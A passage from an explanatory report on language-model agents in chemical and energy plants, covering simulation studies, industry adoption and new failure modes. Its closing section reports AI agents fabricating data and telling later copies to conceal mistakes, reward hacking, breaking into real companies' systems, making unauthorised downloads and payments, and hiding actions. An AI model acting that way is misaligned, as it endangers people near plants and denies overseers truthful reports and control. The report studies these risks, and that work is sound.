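Q is the rate of heat removal, S is the surface area, T is the reactor temperature and Tc is the coolant temperature. Fouling reduces U, which measures how easily heat gets through.

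As U falls, the temperature controller compensates by opening the cooling valve further to bring in more cold water. This hides the problem until the valve reaches its limit. The reactor then heats up, and a hotter reaction usually runs faster and releases still more heat.

The temperature controller can move only the cooling valve, so it has no other way to respond. In the simulation, the agent lowered the feed setpoint instead. With less material entering, the reaction produced less heat, and the available cooling was sufficient again. The reactor settled at a stable temperature but made less product.

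An experienced operator would probably do the same, but so could a simple rule that cuts the feed whenever the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising. The example shows that the agent can make a sensible trade-off, but it doesn't show that a language model is needed to make it.

Earlier work by the same group helps explain why the design leaves moment-to-moment control to conventional controllers. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models directly set the power of two small heaters but held the temperature less accurately than an ordinary feedback controller. The models sometimes failed to account for heat losses or gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one comparison, a model's temperature forecast was 3.3°C too high after 30 seconds.

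The models did better at planning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route through randomly generated maps of operating states within five retries, though a standard search algorithm can do this too. Gill and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a clogged pipe in the mixing unit. It got all 15 required actions right when given a plain-text description of the plant, and 12 when given the same information as simulation code.

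### A larger plant with several faults

Two later studies address some of the limits of these tests. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column that make acetone, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions. It ran 20 scenarios, half of them with two or three faults at once. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

They then compared five ways of checking an agent's proposals, using four small language models. In the main comparison, the agent decided what to do when a fault appeared, and decided a second time only if a serious new alarm or pump failure followed. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

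| Check on proposals | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ADMIT rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Even without a validator, the agent could choose only from a short list of actions and had no control over the safety functions. Within those limits, the three stronger models did about as well without a validator as with one. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The rules helped Llama 3.2 3B most, perhaps because the form it had to fill in guided it towards a usable action. The researchers also helped develop the ADMIT rules, so this was not an independent test.

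Validation mattered more when the agent could act every five minutes. GPT-5 nano then had nine stops without a validator and five with either the digital twin or the ADMIT rules. Using a second call to the same model as the validator led to 11 stops, perhaps because a model reviewing its own proposal can repeat the error that produced it.

One of the unchecked failures was a leak from the drum that collects liquid at the top of the column. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which made the controller draw off even more liquid. The leak began at minute 10 of the simulation, and the plant tripped at about minute 23. Without an agent, it would have tripped at about minute 46. In further trials, giving the models more information about the plant did not reliably prevent such mistakes.

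Many of the successes required only starting a standby pump, which a simple automatic rule could also do. Four other scenarios involved a severe loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid. The researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits in these scenarios, so the right response would have been to call for help or begin an orderly shutdown.

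### Newer models on a standard test plant

Alhazmi, a researcher at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested more capable models from 2026 on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant. The simulated plant's linked reactor, separator and stripper are unstable without control. The models could change setpoints within limits, switch on two prepared control functions, run prepared procedures such as a staged production cut, shut the plant down or do nothing.

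The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times for 48 simulated hours. With basic control, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39, as did the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sonnet-5 with less reasoning did so in 38 and GLM-5.2 in 37, so the plant tripped in three of the 156 runs with a language model.

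This is strong evidence that current models can choose sensible actions on a plant-wide process when engineers have prepared the options. It is weaker evidence that the plant needs a language model, because the plant's established advanced control also succeeded in all 39 runs, as did a fixed table of rules that used the same prepared functions.

The clearest difference was in diagnosis. Sonnet-5 named the true cause in all 15 runs in which basic control would have tripped, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table. A correct diagnosis could help operators decide what to repair. But the scoring was generous, because a run counted as correct if the model named the true cause at any of up to 12 decision points, and final diagnoses were less accurate.

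Removing the validator changed none of Sonnet-5's outcomes. In the original runs, the validator had rejected only three of the model's proposals, all at or just beyond a fixed limit, and the simulation check had rejected none. This suggests the model's own choices were good, but the test could not measure how well the validator would stop dangerous proposals, because the model made almost none.

A validator can miss failures like GLM-5.2's. In one run, a disturbance would have settled by itself, but the model mistook it for a compound fault and made a series of changes. Each change passed the checks, but together they drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Across all the models, the agent acted in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. Only the GLM-5.2 run ended in a trip, but every needless change gives the agent another chance to cause a fault.

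The test also gives little evidence of whether a model would shut a plant down when it should. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure, and every scenario that tripped under basic control was recoverable. No model initiated a shutdown. In a real plant with a fault like the condenser failure in *OperAItor*, trying to keep the plant running could be more dangerous than shutting it down.

### Time to decide

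A recovery plan is useful only if it arrives before the plant trips. In the tests on the mixing unit and the reactor, complete runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds of computing time, depending on the process and the model. That is quick enough for many slow processes. Individual calls to the language model took only about two to three seconds, and retrieval, simulation and checking accounted for much of the remaining time.

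Bigger simulations and local computers can make the delay much longer. In *OperAItor*, a failed pump at the top of the column could stop the plant about seven minutes after the fault. Mistral 7B, running on the researchers' own hardware, averaged 405 seconds (almost seven minutes) per decision with the digital twin. The simulated plant survived such delays only because Vyas and Mercangöz paused its clock while the agent worked.

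In the 2025 heater experiment, the model took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, to make a decision on the physical equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz found that the temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so the model was working from outdated readings and needed more retries. The Tennessee Eastman test treated this delay more realistically than *OperAItor* did, with a fixed three-minute wait before each action. But that process is slow, and in one example it took about six hours to trip under basic control.

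Running the model on a cloud service adds network delays, sends plant information to an outside company and makes recovery depend on an internet connection. The supplier may also change the model without notice. A model on the plant's own computers avoids most of these problems but is usually less capable.

### Knowledge of the plant

Vyas and colleagues expect the knowledge graph to be the largest cost of deployment. Engineers have to collect piping diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and fault records, reconcile them and convert them into one set of links. The *OperAItor* graph contains 680 items and 1,157 links for a simulated plant. A real site would need far more, and its documents may be out of date. Software can extract some of this information, but people still have to review anything that affects safety. Engineers would also have to update the graph whenever the plant changed,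 or the agent might rely on a valve that had been removed.

The experiments mostly did not test whether a language model could identify the fault. In the mixing-unit and reactor tests, the monitoring software gave the model that information. *OperAItor* did test diagnosis. When its monitoring first confirmed a fault, the rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, and GPT-5 nano did so in 15. Some faults looked alike at first, such as vent restrictions and false pressure readings.

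Digital twins are also limited because they cannot copy a real plant exactly. The twin in *OperAItor* matched its simulated plant exactly, including the faults. In the Tennessee Eastman test, the validator's simulation had no information about the true disturbance, and Alhazmi found that the validator could approve an action that later contributed to a trip.

The main argument for using a language model is that it might handle a fault nobody foresaw. Yet Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their digital twin can test a proposal only against faults that someone has already modelled. For a truly new fault, the simulation may predict the wrong result with high confidence. A fixed pressure limit doesn't have this weakness, because it applies no matter why the pressure rose.

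## How are industry leaders proceeding, and why more slowly than manufacturers?

The energy and chemical companies that have published their plans mostly use language-model agents for planning, engineering and maintenance. People and conventional control systems still run the plants, apart from a few trials of agents in control rooms. Executives usually say they are moving slowly because a mistake could be dangerous. That is a real reason, and so are money, old equipment and habit. By some measures, though, these companies are ahead of other manufacturers.

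### Office and engineering work first

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state-owned oil company, has adopted agents on an unusually large scale. Tayba Al Hashmi, who runs its offshore business, told the ADIPEC energy conference in November that the company had deployed thousands of agents built by its employees. According to Khaleej Times' *Adnoc expands AI across energy operations, with 70 robotic use cases* (2026), the group also has more than 200 AI applications, some still under development. Al Hashmi expected AI to support more operating decisions while people kept final responsibility.

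At the same conference, ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. ADNOC will be the first energy company to deploy OpenAI Frontier, a platform that coordinates agents across a business. The agents will first plan the development of whole oil fields, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. ADNOC now studies the reservoir, surface equipment and economics one after another. It wants the agents to combine these studies, and expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. Other agents will continuously forecast supply, demand and prices to estimate what each barrel is worth while it is still underground. People will oversee "consequential decisions", a term that ADNOC can define for itself.

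Emerson also keeps its agents away from direct control of the process. Besides its refinery planning tools, the company has added an agent to HYSYS, a chemical process simulator. The Canadian Mining Journal reports that engineers can ask the agent in ordinary language why a simulation fails to reach a solution, or which method to use for calculating a fluid's properties. A wrong answer can make the plant model inaccurate, but it causes harm only if someone then uses that model to build or run the plant.

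Shell started with maintenance, where it has used software from the US company C3 AI since 2018 to look for early signs of equipment failure. The software now covers more than 13,000 pieces of equipment. In June 2026 C3 AI announced that Shell would add agents for "root cause analysis and remediation", without specifying whether remediation means drafting a repair order or something more direct. Shell is also working with the oilfield services company SLB on agents intended to increase what its reservoir, well and production specialists can do, according to MarineLink's *SLB, Shell to Accelerate Digital Solutions for Upstream Operations* (2025).

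BASF, the German chemical company, first collected its production, supply and research data in one place. Former employees described to the market research firm IoT Analytics two uses of AI built on this data, neither of which involves a running reactor. They said AI had cut the cost of forecasting demand by more than 90% and shortened some work on improving molecules from six months to between six and eight weeks.

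BASF is also exploring inspection robots at its Chinese sites, Chemical Processing's *BASF, Sevnce Robotics Sign China Automation Agreement* reports. Sevnce builds the robots for places with flammable or explosive material, so that people don't have to face the danger. ADNOC already has a robot that looks for gas leaks and hot spots at a compression plant, and is developing a heavier one that can turn valves. Turning a valve changes the process just as a command from the control system would. Restrictions on the control network would not stop the robot, so it would need its own limits.

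Dow, the US chemical company, is cutting 4,500 jobs, about 13% of its workforce, in a restructuring that will also expand automation and AI, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Dow cuts 4,500 jobs as automation and AI expand*. But analysts cited in Chemical Processing's *Dow CEO to Step Down, Announces New Leader* consider AI in core chemical manufacturing to be at an early stage, because safety, reliability and the complexity of the processes limit how quickly companies can deploy it.

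### Remote platforms with people in charge

The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is designing its Yggdrasil project, more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, for remote operation from the start. Staff in a Stavanger control room will run its three production platforms. Two will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP wants the third to be empty for periods. Production should start in 2027.

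Siemens Energy supplies the platforms' control systems, and Gerhard Koch, a vice president there, describes the plan in the trade magazine POWER. At first, AI will detect anomalies, rank the actions that need attention and draft shift plans. Koch wants people to keep final authority and AI to work alongside control logic that always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks slight variation in an algorithm's answers is acceptable for drafting a report, but a risk in a process plant.

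"Final authority" is a broad term. It can describe an operator who approves every change (the third rung on the ladder of authority) and, arguably, one who can only switch the AI off (the fifth rung).

In the longer term, Aker BP wants to start up a platform at the press of one button. Pumps, compressors and wells must be restarted in a precise order, and well pressures vary from day to day. Koch estimates that one misstep can lose up to a week of production or require technicians to fly out by helicopter. A one-button start-up does not necessarily need an agent that chooses its own steps, since engineers could program the sequence and the checks between steps. Removing people from a platform exposes fewer of them to harm, but it also leaves nobody there to read a gauge or close a valve when the remote system fails.

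### "A semi-autonomous world"

Suppliers of control-room AI often describe partial autonomy as the goal. At a Fortune conference on October 1, 2026, Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said that industrial customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while the most advanced models "could be at 85%". *Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports no task or test behind either number, so the figures are better read as an executive's description of a gap than as measurements. Venkatarayalu expected "a semi-autonomous world" in which operators gradually build trust in the systems.

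AJ Wijesinghe, chief AI officer of the water-treatment and hygiene company Ecolab, said on the same panel that agent technology "is not matured enough" to run at scale on its own. His company prefers a "human in the lead". He also gave cost as a reason. Using the best available model for high-volume work sometimes cost Ecolab more than employing people, though the company has since cut that cost by about 70% to 80%.

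Honeywell's process automation business has been bolder. When it launched Experion Cognition in June, its president, Jim Masso, said the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production" (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*). In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026), who writes for Honeywell, says an agent in the Borouge trial at Ruwais found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight", and calls this closed-loop operation. This goes further than the company's earlier descriptions of the trial.

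On that account, the trial reached the fifth rung. But Ford does not specify which corrections the agent made, what limits it had or whether a language model chose its actions. WAM reports that Borouge plans further demonstrations and will assess whether to extend the technology across Ruwais. The company began a separate trial of autonomous control-room operation with Yokogawa in August 2025, which suggests that it is still comparing approaches.

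Ford wants plant owners to extend AI's authority one step at a time, with explicit rules for what it may recommend, what it may carry out and when people or existing automation take precedence. He expects that AI may soon be able to do more than owners will let it. Honeywell would profit from a faster handover, but its next announced refinery customer, the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, is starting by giving AI less authority. Honeywell's AI will identify production constraints and support operating decisions there, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

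Schneider Electric has run a similar trial with ADNOC's refining business. For seven months, its AI optimised hydrogen and energy use on a hydrotreater, a unit that removes impurities such as sulphur from oil by reacting them with hydrogen. *Global Autonomous Adoption* (Soyka, 2026) quotes the supplier as describing the result as a "semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operations model". That description covers most of the autonomy ladder, and the article gives no figures for the savings.

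Leonardo Machado of Shape Digital, which sells AI for oil and gas equipment, told the Emirates news agency WAM (2026) that agents should be part of everyday operations in the industry within five years. He recommended first running pilots to check the quality of sensor data and the accuracy of models. Everyday operations include much paperwork and maintenance, so his forecast could come true even if agents never change a setpoint.

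### Are hazardous industries really slower?

Official statistics suggest the opposite. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* uses a 2024 survey of companies with at least ten employees, conducted by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The table shows the share of companies in each industry that used AI in production, including for maintenance forecasts, quality control and autonomous robots.

| Industry in the EU | Companies using AI in production, 2024 |
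|---|---|
| Petroleum refining | 10.7% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.6% |
| Electronics | 6.0% |
| Transport equipment | 5.9% |
| Electrical equipment | 5.1% |
| All manufacturing | 2.8% |

In the survey, refiners were well ahead of car and electronics makers in using AI. Part of the difference probably comes from size, since refiners tend to be large and large companies adopt AI more often. The survey also does not distinguish a company that uses AI to predict pump failures from one that lets AI set a furnace temperature, so it cannot show which industries give AI more authority. According to the OECD, no statistics are detailed enough to compare continuous production, as in a refinery, with discrete manufacturing, which makes separate items such as cars or phones.

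Process plants were also early to adopt closed-loop optimisation, since they began using model predictive control decades ago. For a report published in May 2026, IoT Analytics surveyed 120 senior people at process manufacturers in seven industries and found that 78% had deployed advanced process control, which includes model predictive control. Even so, the firm considers process manufacturers typically slower than discrete ones to adopt digital technology, though oil and gas is often an exception. More respondents were exploring AI optimisation (38%) than any other technology, but few had deployed AI.

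Schneider Electric commissioned a survey of 400 senior executives and plant managers in energy and chemicals across 12 countries, and the results were more optimistic. Respondents rated their organisations' autonomy at 3.52 out of 5 on average, and aimed for 4.02 by 2030. If 5 means full autonomy, the current rating is hard to reconcile with the published cases, in which closed-loop AI runs single units or parts of them. Respondents were rating their own companies for a sponsor that sells autonomous systems, and they may have counted conventional automation.

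Manufacturers in general call themselves cautious about agents too. The data-software company Snowflake surveyed 2,050 executives, nearly 300 of them in manufacturing. *Comment les industriels optimisent leur retour sur investissement opérationnel* (2026) reports that 25% of the manufacturers describe their approach to agents as "cautious exploration", making them the most cautious sector surveyed. Yet 51% planned to have agents in live use within 12 months. The published results don't separate car factories from chemical plants, and an agent in live use might only reorder parts.

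There is good evidence that hazardous industries are slower than manufacturers to replace equipment and digital systems, but they are not slower in closed-loop optimisation. None of these surveys compares how much the two groups let agents do without approval. Hazardous industries are plausibly slower there too, because of what the agents would control. In a Deloitte survey, 32% of process manufacturers saw the greatest potential for AI in the chemical or physical transformation of materials, more than chose any other area. A wrong action in that work can start a fire or a toxic release.

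### A faulty batch and a runaway reaction

Suppose an AI on an assembly line sets a machine slightly wrong and produces 500 faulty circuit boards. An inspector finds the fault, stops the line and sets the boards aside. The company loses the boards and some production time, but the damage doesn't grow while people work out what happened.

Heat can build up very quickly in a reactor when the reaction produces heat. As a rule of thumb, many reactions run, and release heat, about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant.

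In a reactor at 80°C with coolant at 30°C and the cooling valve fully open, the cooling might remove heat only just as fast as the reaction produces it. If a wrong setting then warms the reactor to 90°C, it produces about twice as much heat, but the cooling removes only 20% more because the temperature difference has grown from 50°C to 60°C. At 100°C, the reactor produces four times the original heat and the cooling removes 40% more. Unless someone cuts the feed, stops the reaction or relieves the pressure, the temperature keeps climbing until the reactants run out or the vessel fails.

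Factory robots and presses can also kill, and a defective brake can cause deaths long after it leaves the factory. But the manufacturer can usually test brakes before selling them and recall them afterwards, while a plant operator cannot retrieve a vapour cloud once it has escaped. The severity of possible harm is therefore a real safety reason to withhold authority from agents, but for particular actions rather than across a whole industry.

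### Continuous running and old equipment

An assembly line can stop between shifts, so engineers can try new software on one workstation, inspect the first items and restore the old version if those items are defective. A refinery or large chemical plant runs day and night, and each unit feeds others. Stopping one unit disrupts those connected to it, and shutdowns and restarts are themselves dangerous. If the AI is switched off, something else therefore has to take over the running process smoothly.

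Owners leave work that requires empty or cold equipment for planned shutdowns, which are often several years apart. If a new agent needs an extra sensor inside a vessel, missing one shutdown can mean waiting years for the next. This is a practical constraint more than a safety argument, and it doesn't apply to every project, because an AI that sends setpoints through an existing control system may need no new valves or wiring. Even then the work can be slow. At Yokkaichi, formal adoption of a controller for two valves came about two and a half years after the project started.

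Updating software is also harder. Venkatarayalu pointed out that a Tesla can be out of use for an hour and a half while it updates, but a building cannot. He was talking about offices and similar buildings, and the problem is greater for a running furnace.

Process equipment also lasts longer than equipment in discrete manufacturing, typically 20 to 50 years compared with 5 to 20, according to IoT Analytics. Old control systems may record measurements without the information needed to interpret them, such as which product the plant was making or whether a pump was under repair. IoT Analytics considers it unrealistic to replace equipment more than 30 years old all at once, because of the risk to continuous operation. It recommends building a digital twin of the existing plant, then moving from decision support to optimisers and eventually to agents that control the process. Shell has chosen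 to modernise the control system at its Scotford refinery in Canada, with Schneider Electric's help.

Old equipment is a poor safety reason to delay AI indefinitely. A plant with unreliable sensors shouldn't hand control to an AI that depends on them, but its operators are already getting bad readings from the same sensors, so the owners have a safety reason to replace them whether or not they want AI.

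### Too few faults to learn from

A factory that makes 10,000 parts a day with a defect rate of 1% produces 100 defective parts daily. An AI can learn from them, and engineers can soon measure how many it misses. By contrast, a well-run distillation column might have one serious upset a year, possibly with a different cause each time. The OECD lists scarce data on rare failures as a barrier to predicting breakdowns.

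Owners cannot know how well the AI would perform in abnormal conditions, which is probably the strongest reason to delay closed-loop control in those conditions. But waiting does little to fix this, because at one upset a year, ten years would add only ten examples. Owners could learn faster by pooling fault records across sites, testing agents on simulated faults and running them on live data without acting on their decisions.

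### Reviews, liability and insurance

Before changing equipment, procedures or control logic, a hazardous plant carries out a formal review called management of change. Engineers ask what the change could affect, including equipment that seems unrelated, and who needs new instructions or training. Language models complicate this because suppliers may release a new version every few months, and a version that performs better on average may perform worse on a particular fault. A plant that reviews each version will therefore adopt updates more slowly than an office that accepts them automatically.

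The review protects people only if it examines the right things. If a committee spends as many months on an agent that searches maintenance manuals as on one that writes reactor setpoints, it is spending too much effort on the first or too little on the second.

Liability gives plant owners a further reason to hold back. After an accident, the owner usually has to answer to regulators, neighbours and courts, no matter who supplied the software, and software contracts often cap what the supplier would pay. The owner may have to share an agent's savings with the supplier but would bear most of the loss from an accident. That makes the owner more careful than the supplier, which helps safety even though the motive is financial.

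Insurers have a related difficulty because they estimate risks largely from past losses, and language-model agents have almost no history of controlling hazardous plants. An insurer might ask for more evidence or charge more. It is unclear how far this slows adoption. According to the OECD, concern about legal consequences kept 4.9% of EU manufacturers from using AI, but insurance isn't among the main barriers in its figures or in Schneider Electric's.

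### Caution or inertia?

In Schneider Electric's survey, the barrier to autonomy that executives named most often was high upfront costs (34%), followed by old systems (30%), resistance to AI (27%), cybersecurity (26%) and uncertainty about regulation (25%). Cybersecurity is a safety matter in a plant where an intruder could reach the controls. Jeff Miller, chief executive of the oilfield services company Halliburton, warned at ADIPEC that what looks like a problem for office computing is now one for operational technology. But more executives named cost and old systems than cybersecurity, so those who describe their pace as prudent may be limited partly by their budgets.

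Resistance to AI is harder to classify. Some of it is ordinary dislike of change. IoT Analytics observes that operators have often relied on intuition and need time to trust an AI's conclusions. But operators would also be among the first people hurt by a bad decision, and they may know of faults that aren't in the plant's records.

Vivek Kapoor of Schneider Electric argues that bias might lead human operators to ignore certain alarms to avoid missing production targets, whereas an autonomous system might not ignore them. That depends on how engineers design the system, because an AI rewarded mainly for output could learn to run just as close to operating limits.

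One way to tell caution from inertia is to ask a company what evidence would persuade it to give an agent more authority. A cautious owner might keep an agent in advisory mode until it has gone a year without recommending anything that would have crossed a safety limit, and has correctly handled a set of simulated faults. Staff can check the agent's progress against those criteria. A company that has run the same pilot for three years without deciding what result would justify the next step is more likely to be stuck. The question also reveals haste, because a company that expands an agent's authority on a fixed date, whatever the pilot shows, isn't basing the decision on evidence either.

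## What new kinds of failure do AI agents bring?

Conventional automation usually fails in ways that engineers can list in advance. A pressure transmitter can read too high, read too low, stick at one value or stop sending a signal. A control valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. The false level reading at Texas City was a failure of this kind. Engineers go through a plant item by item, write down what each failure would do and decide which ones need a safeguard.

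Software has always been harder to analyze this way, because programs contain mistakes that nobody has thought of. An AI agent is harder still, because it can do the wrong thing even when none of its parts is broken. Engineers can list only the general ways it can go wrong.

| Failure | Reinforcement-learning controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts or equipment | No | Yes |
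| Gives different answers to the same input | Rarely, once training is over | Yes |
| Drifts when feedstock or equipment changes | Yes | Yes, mainly through outdated documents and new model versions |
| Optimises the measured target at the expense of something unmeasured | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeds its task | No, it has only the outputs that engineers connect | Yes |
| Acts on other agents' mistakes | Yes | Yes |
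| Obeys instructions hidden in data | No, though false readings can mislead it | Yes |

### Invented facts and equipment

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If a plant has pumps called P-101A and P-101B, then P-101C is a likely name even if the plant has no such pump. An agent looking for a replacement for the first two might therefore tell operators to start P-101C.

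Software can catch that mistake by comparing the name with the equipment list. An invented measurement is harder to catch, because a language model tends to produce typical values, which pass any check for unusual ones. If one tube temperature were missing from a furnace's records, an agent preparing a restart might fill in a normal-looking 450°C when the real temperature was much higher.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case in September. When a model could not retrieve earnings figures for a county in California, it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Another case, from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how made-up data could spread through a long job. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it writes itself a summary and continues from that.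 Many copies of the model wrote summaries that included instructions to conceal mistakes, and even to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. This is like a plant operator leaving instructions in a shift handover note to make up missing readings and not report it.

A reinforcement-learning controller can't send a command to a valve that doesn't exist, because it only outputs a number for each valve or setpoint that engineers have connected to it. It may still output a bad number.

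### Different answers to the same input

Because language models are partly random, an agent can handle a fault correctly once and mishandle the same fault the next time. In the simulated mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini recovered from the same weakened pump in only five of ten runs.

If an interlock's logic responds correctly to a set of inputs once, it will do so every time, but a language-model agent can pass a test and fail it on the next run. If an agent makes a dangerous choice in 1% of runs, there is about a 37% chance that 100 trial runs will all go well (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Engineers would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and those runs would cover only one fault under one set of conditions.

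Developers can make a language model always choose the most likely text, which removes most of the randomness. The agent may still react to differences that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which two alarms appear in its prompt. A trained reinforcement-learning controller normally gives the same output for the same readings, because engineers can turn off the random exploration used in training.

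### Drift

A controller learns to run a plant as it was during training, but the plant later changes. Heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity and the refinery buys a different crude oil. For example, a reinforcement-learning controller may have learned how far to open a steam valve to warm a column by one degree. With a lighter feed, opening the valve that far would boil off more vapour and could raise the pressure.

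Engineers call this model drift. It predates AI agents and also affects model predictive controllers. But a predictive controller forecasts each temperature and pressure, so engineers can see the gap between forecast and measurement grow. Many reinforcement-learning controllers output only an action, so engineers have no forecast to compare with the measurements.

A short training period makes an AI agent more likely to misread normal but infrequent events. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent for defending industrial networks that trained on 14 days of traffic. The agent uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live process. Two weeks of traffic may not include a maintenance shutdown, so the agent might mistake the unusual traffic during a shutdown for an attack.

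An instrument's readings can also drift while the process stays the same. In the RISE timber-dryer simulation, agents had to monitor the dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. False moisture readings led to damaged timber without triggering an alarm, Elektroniktidningen reports. Readings are hard to interpret without context, since 50°C is normal in a timber dryer but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is working on ways to tell agents what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable.

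### Optimising the wrong thing

A reinforcement-learning controller learns to do whatever earns the most reward, even if its designers wanted something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of agents that broke into another company's systems, cites a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the AI kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

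Suppose engineers reward a furnace controller for the value of the product minus the cost of fuel. Running the furnace hotter may increase the yield, but it also wears out the tubes sooner. Since the formula omits tube wear, the controller treats it as free. The figures on the operators' screens could keep improving until a tube burst.

Language models can learn a related habit called reward hacking. Developers reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, so the model can earn the same reward by passing the check without doing the work. In one OpenAI training run, an agent asked to recreate a program copied the original and received a positive reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a control room, an agent told to get the number of active alarms below ten might widen the alarm limits instead of dealing with the causes.

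Some models cheat far more often than others. On December 1, the security startup Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks, including reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, but it pays for the public tests itself.

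Plants that want to run a model on their own computers need one whose developer lets others download it. Several such models, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among the worst for cheating in the tracker.

The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%, the lowest of any model, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither benchmark can predict how often an agent would cheat in a refinery, where the opportunities would be different. But even a low rate could add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each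 were independent.

### Exceeding the task

A language-model agent chooses its own steps, so it may choose some that nobody authorised, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller with two valves can only move those valves. For example, a manager might ask an agent to return a unit to full production by morning when a high-temperature limit prevents this. If the agent can edit that limit because another job requires it, it may raise the limit.

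The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to obtain secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left access open. They also weren't told which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

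Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the models had acted recklessly. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped on its own once it recognised that the internet was real, but it continued the attack in most re-runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

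Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulation of its own incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no sign in the original incidents that the models had pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cases had often taken months to discover. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the model went ahead.

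The best known of OpenAI's cases happened in July, when agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

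Milder rule-breaking is more common than break-ins like these, which are rare. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in the institute's study cheated in cybersecurity tests, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. An operator investigating a plant upset therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

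### Agents that rely on one another

When a plant connects several agents, one agent's mistake can become another's input. For example, a maintenance agent might wrongly record a standby pump as repaired. A planning agent could then schedule a higher production rate because the plant appears to have a spare pump, and a control agent could carry out the plan. Neither the planning agent nor the control agent would have made an error, so checking them individually would not reveal the problem.

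Controllers that share equipment can also disturb each other. If two draw on the same steam supply, one may open its valve and lower the pressure. The other then opens its valve to compensate, which lowers the pressure further. Engineers know this problem from conventional control loops, but it is harder to predict when each controller has learned its behaviour separately.

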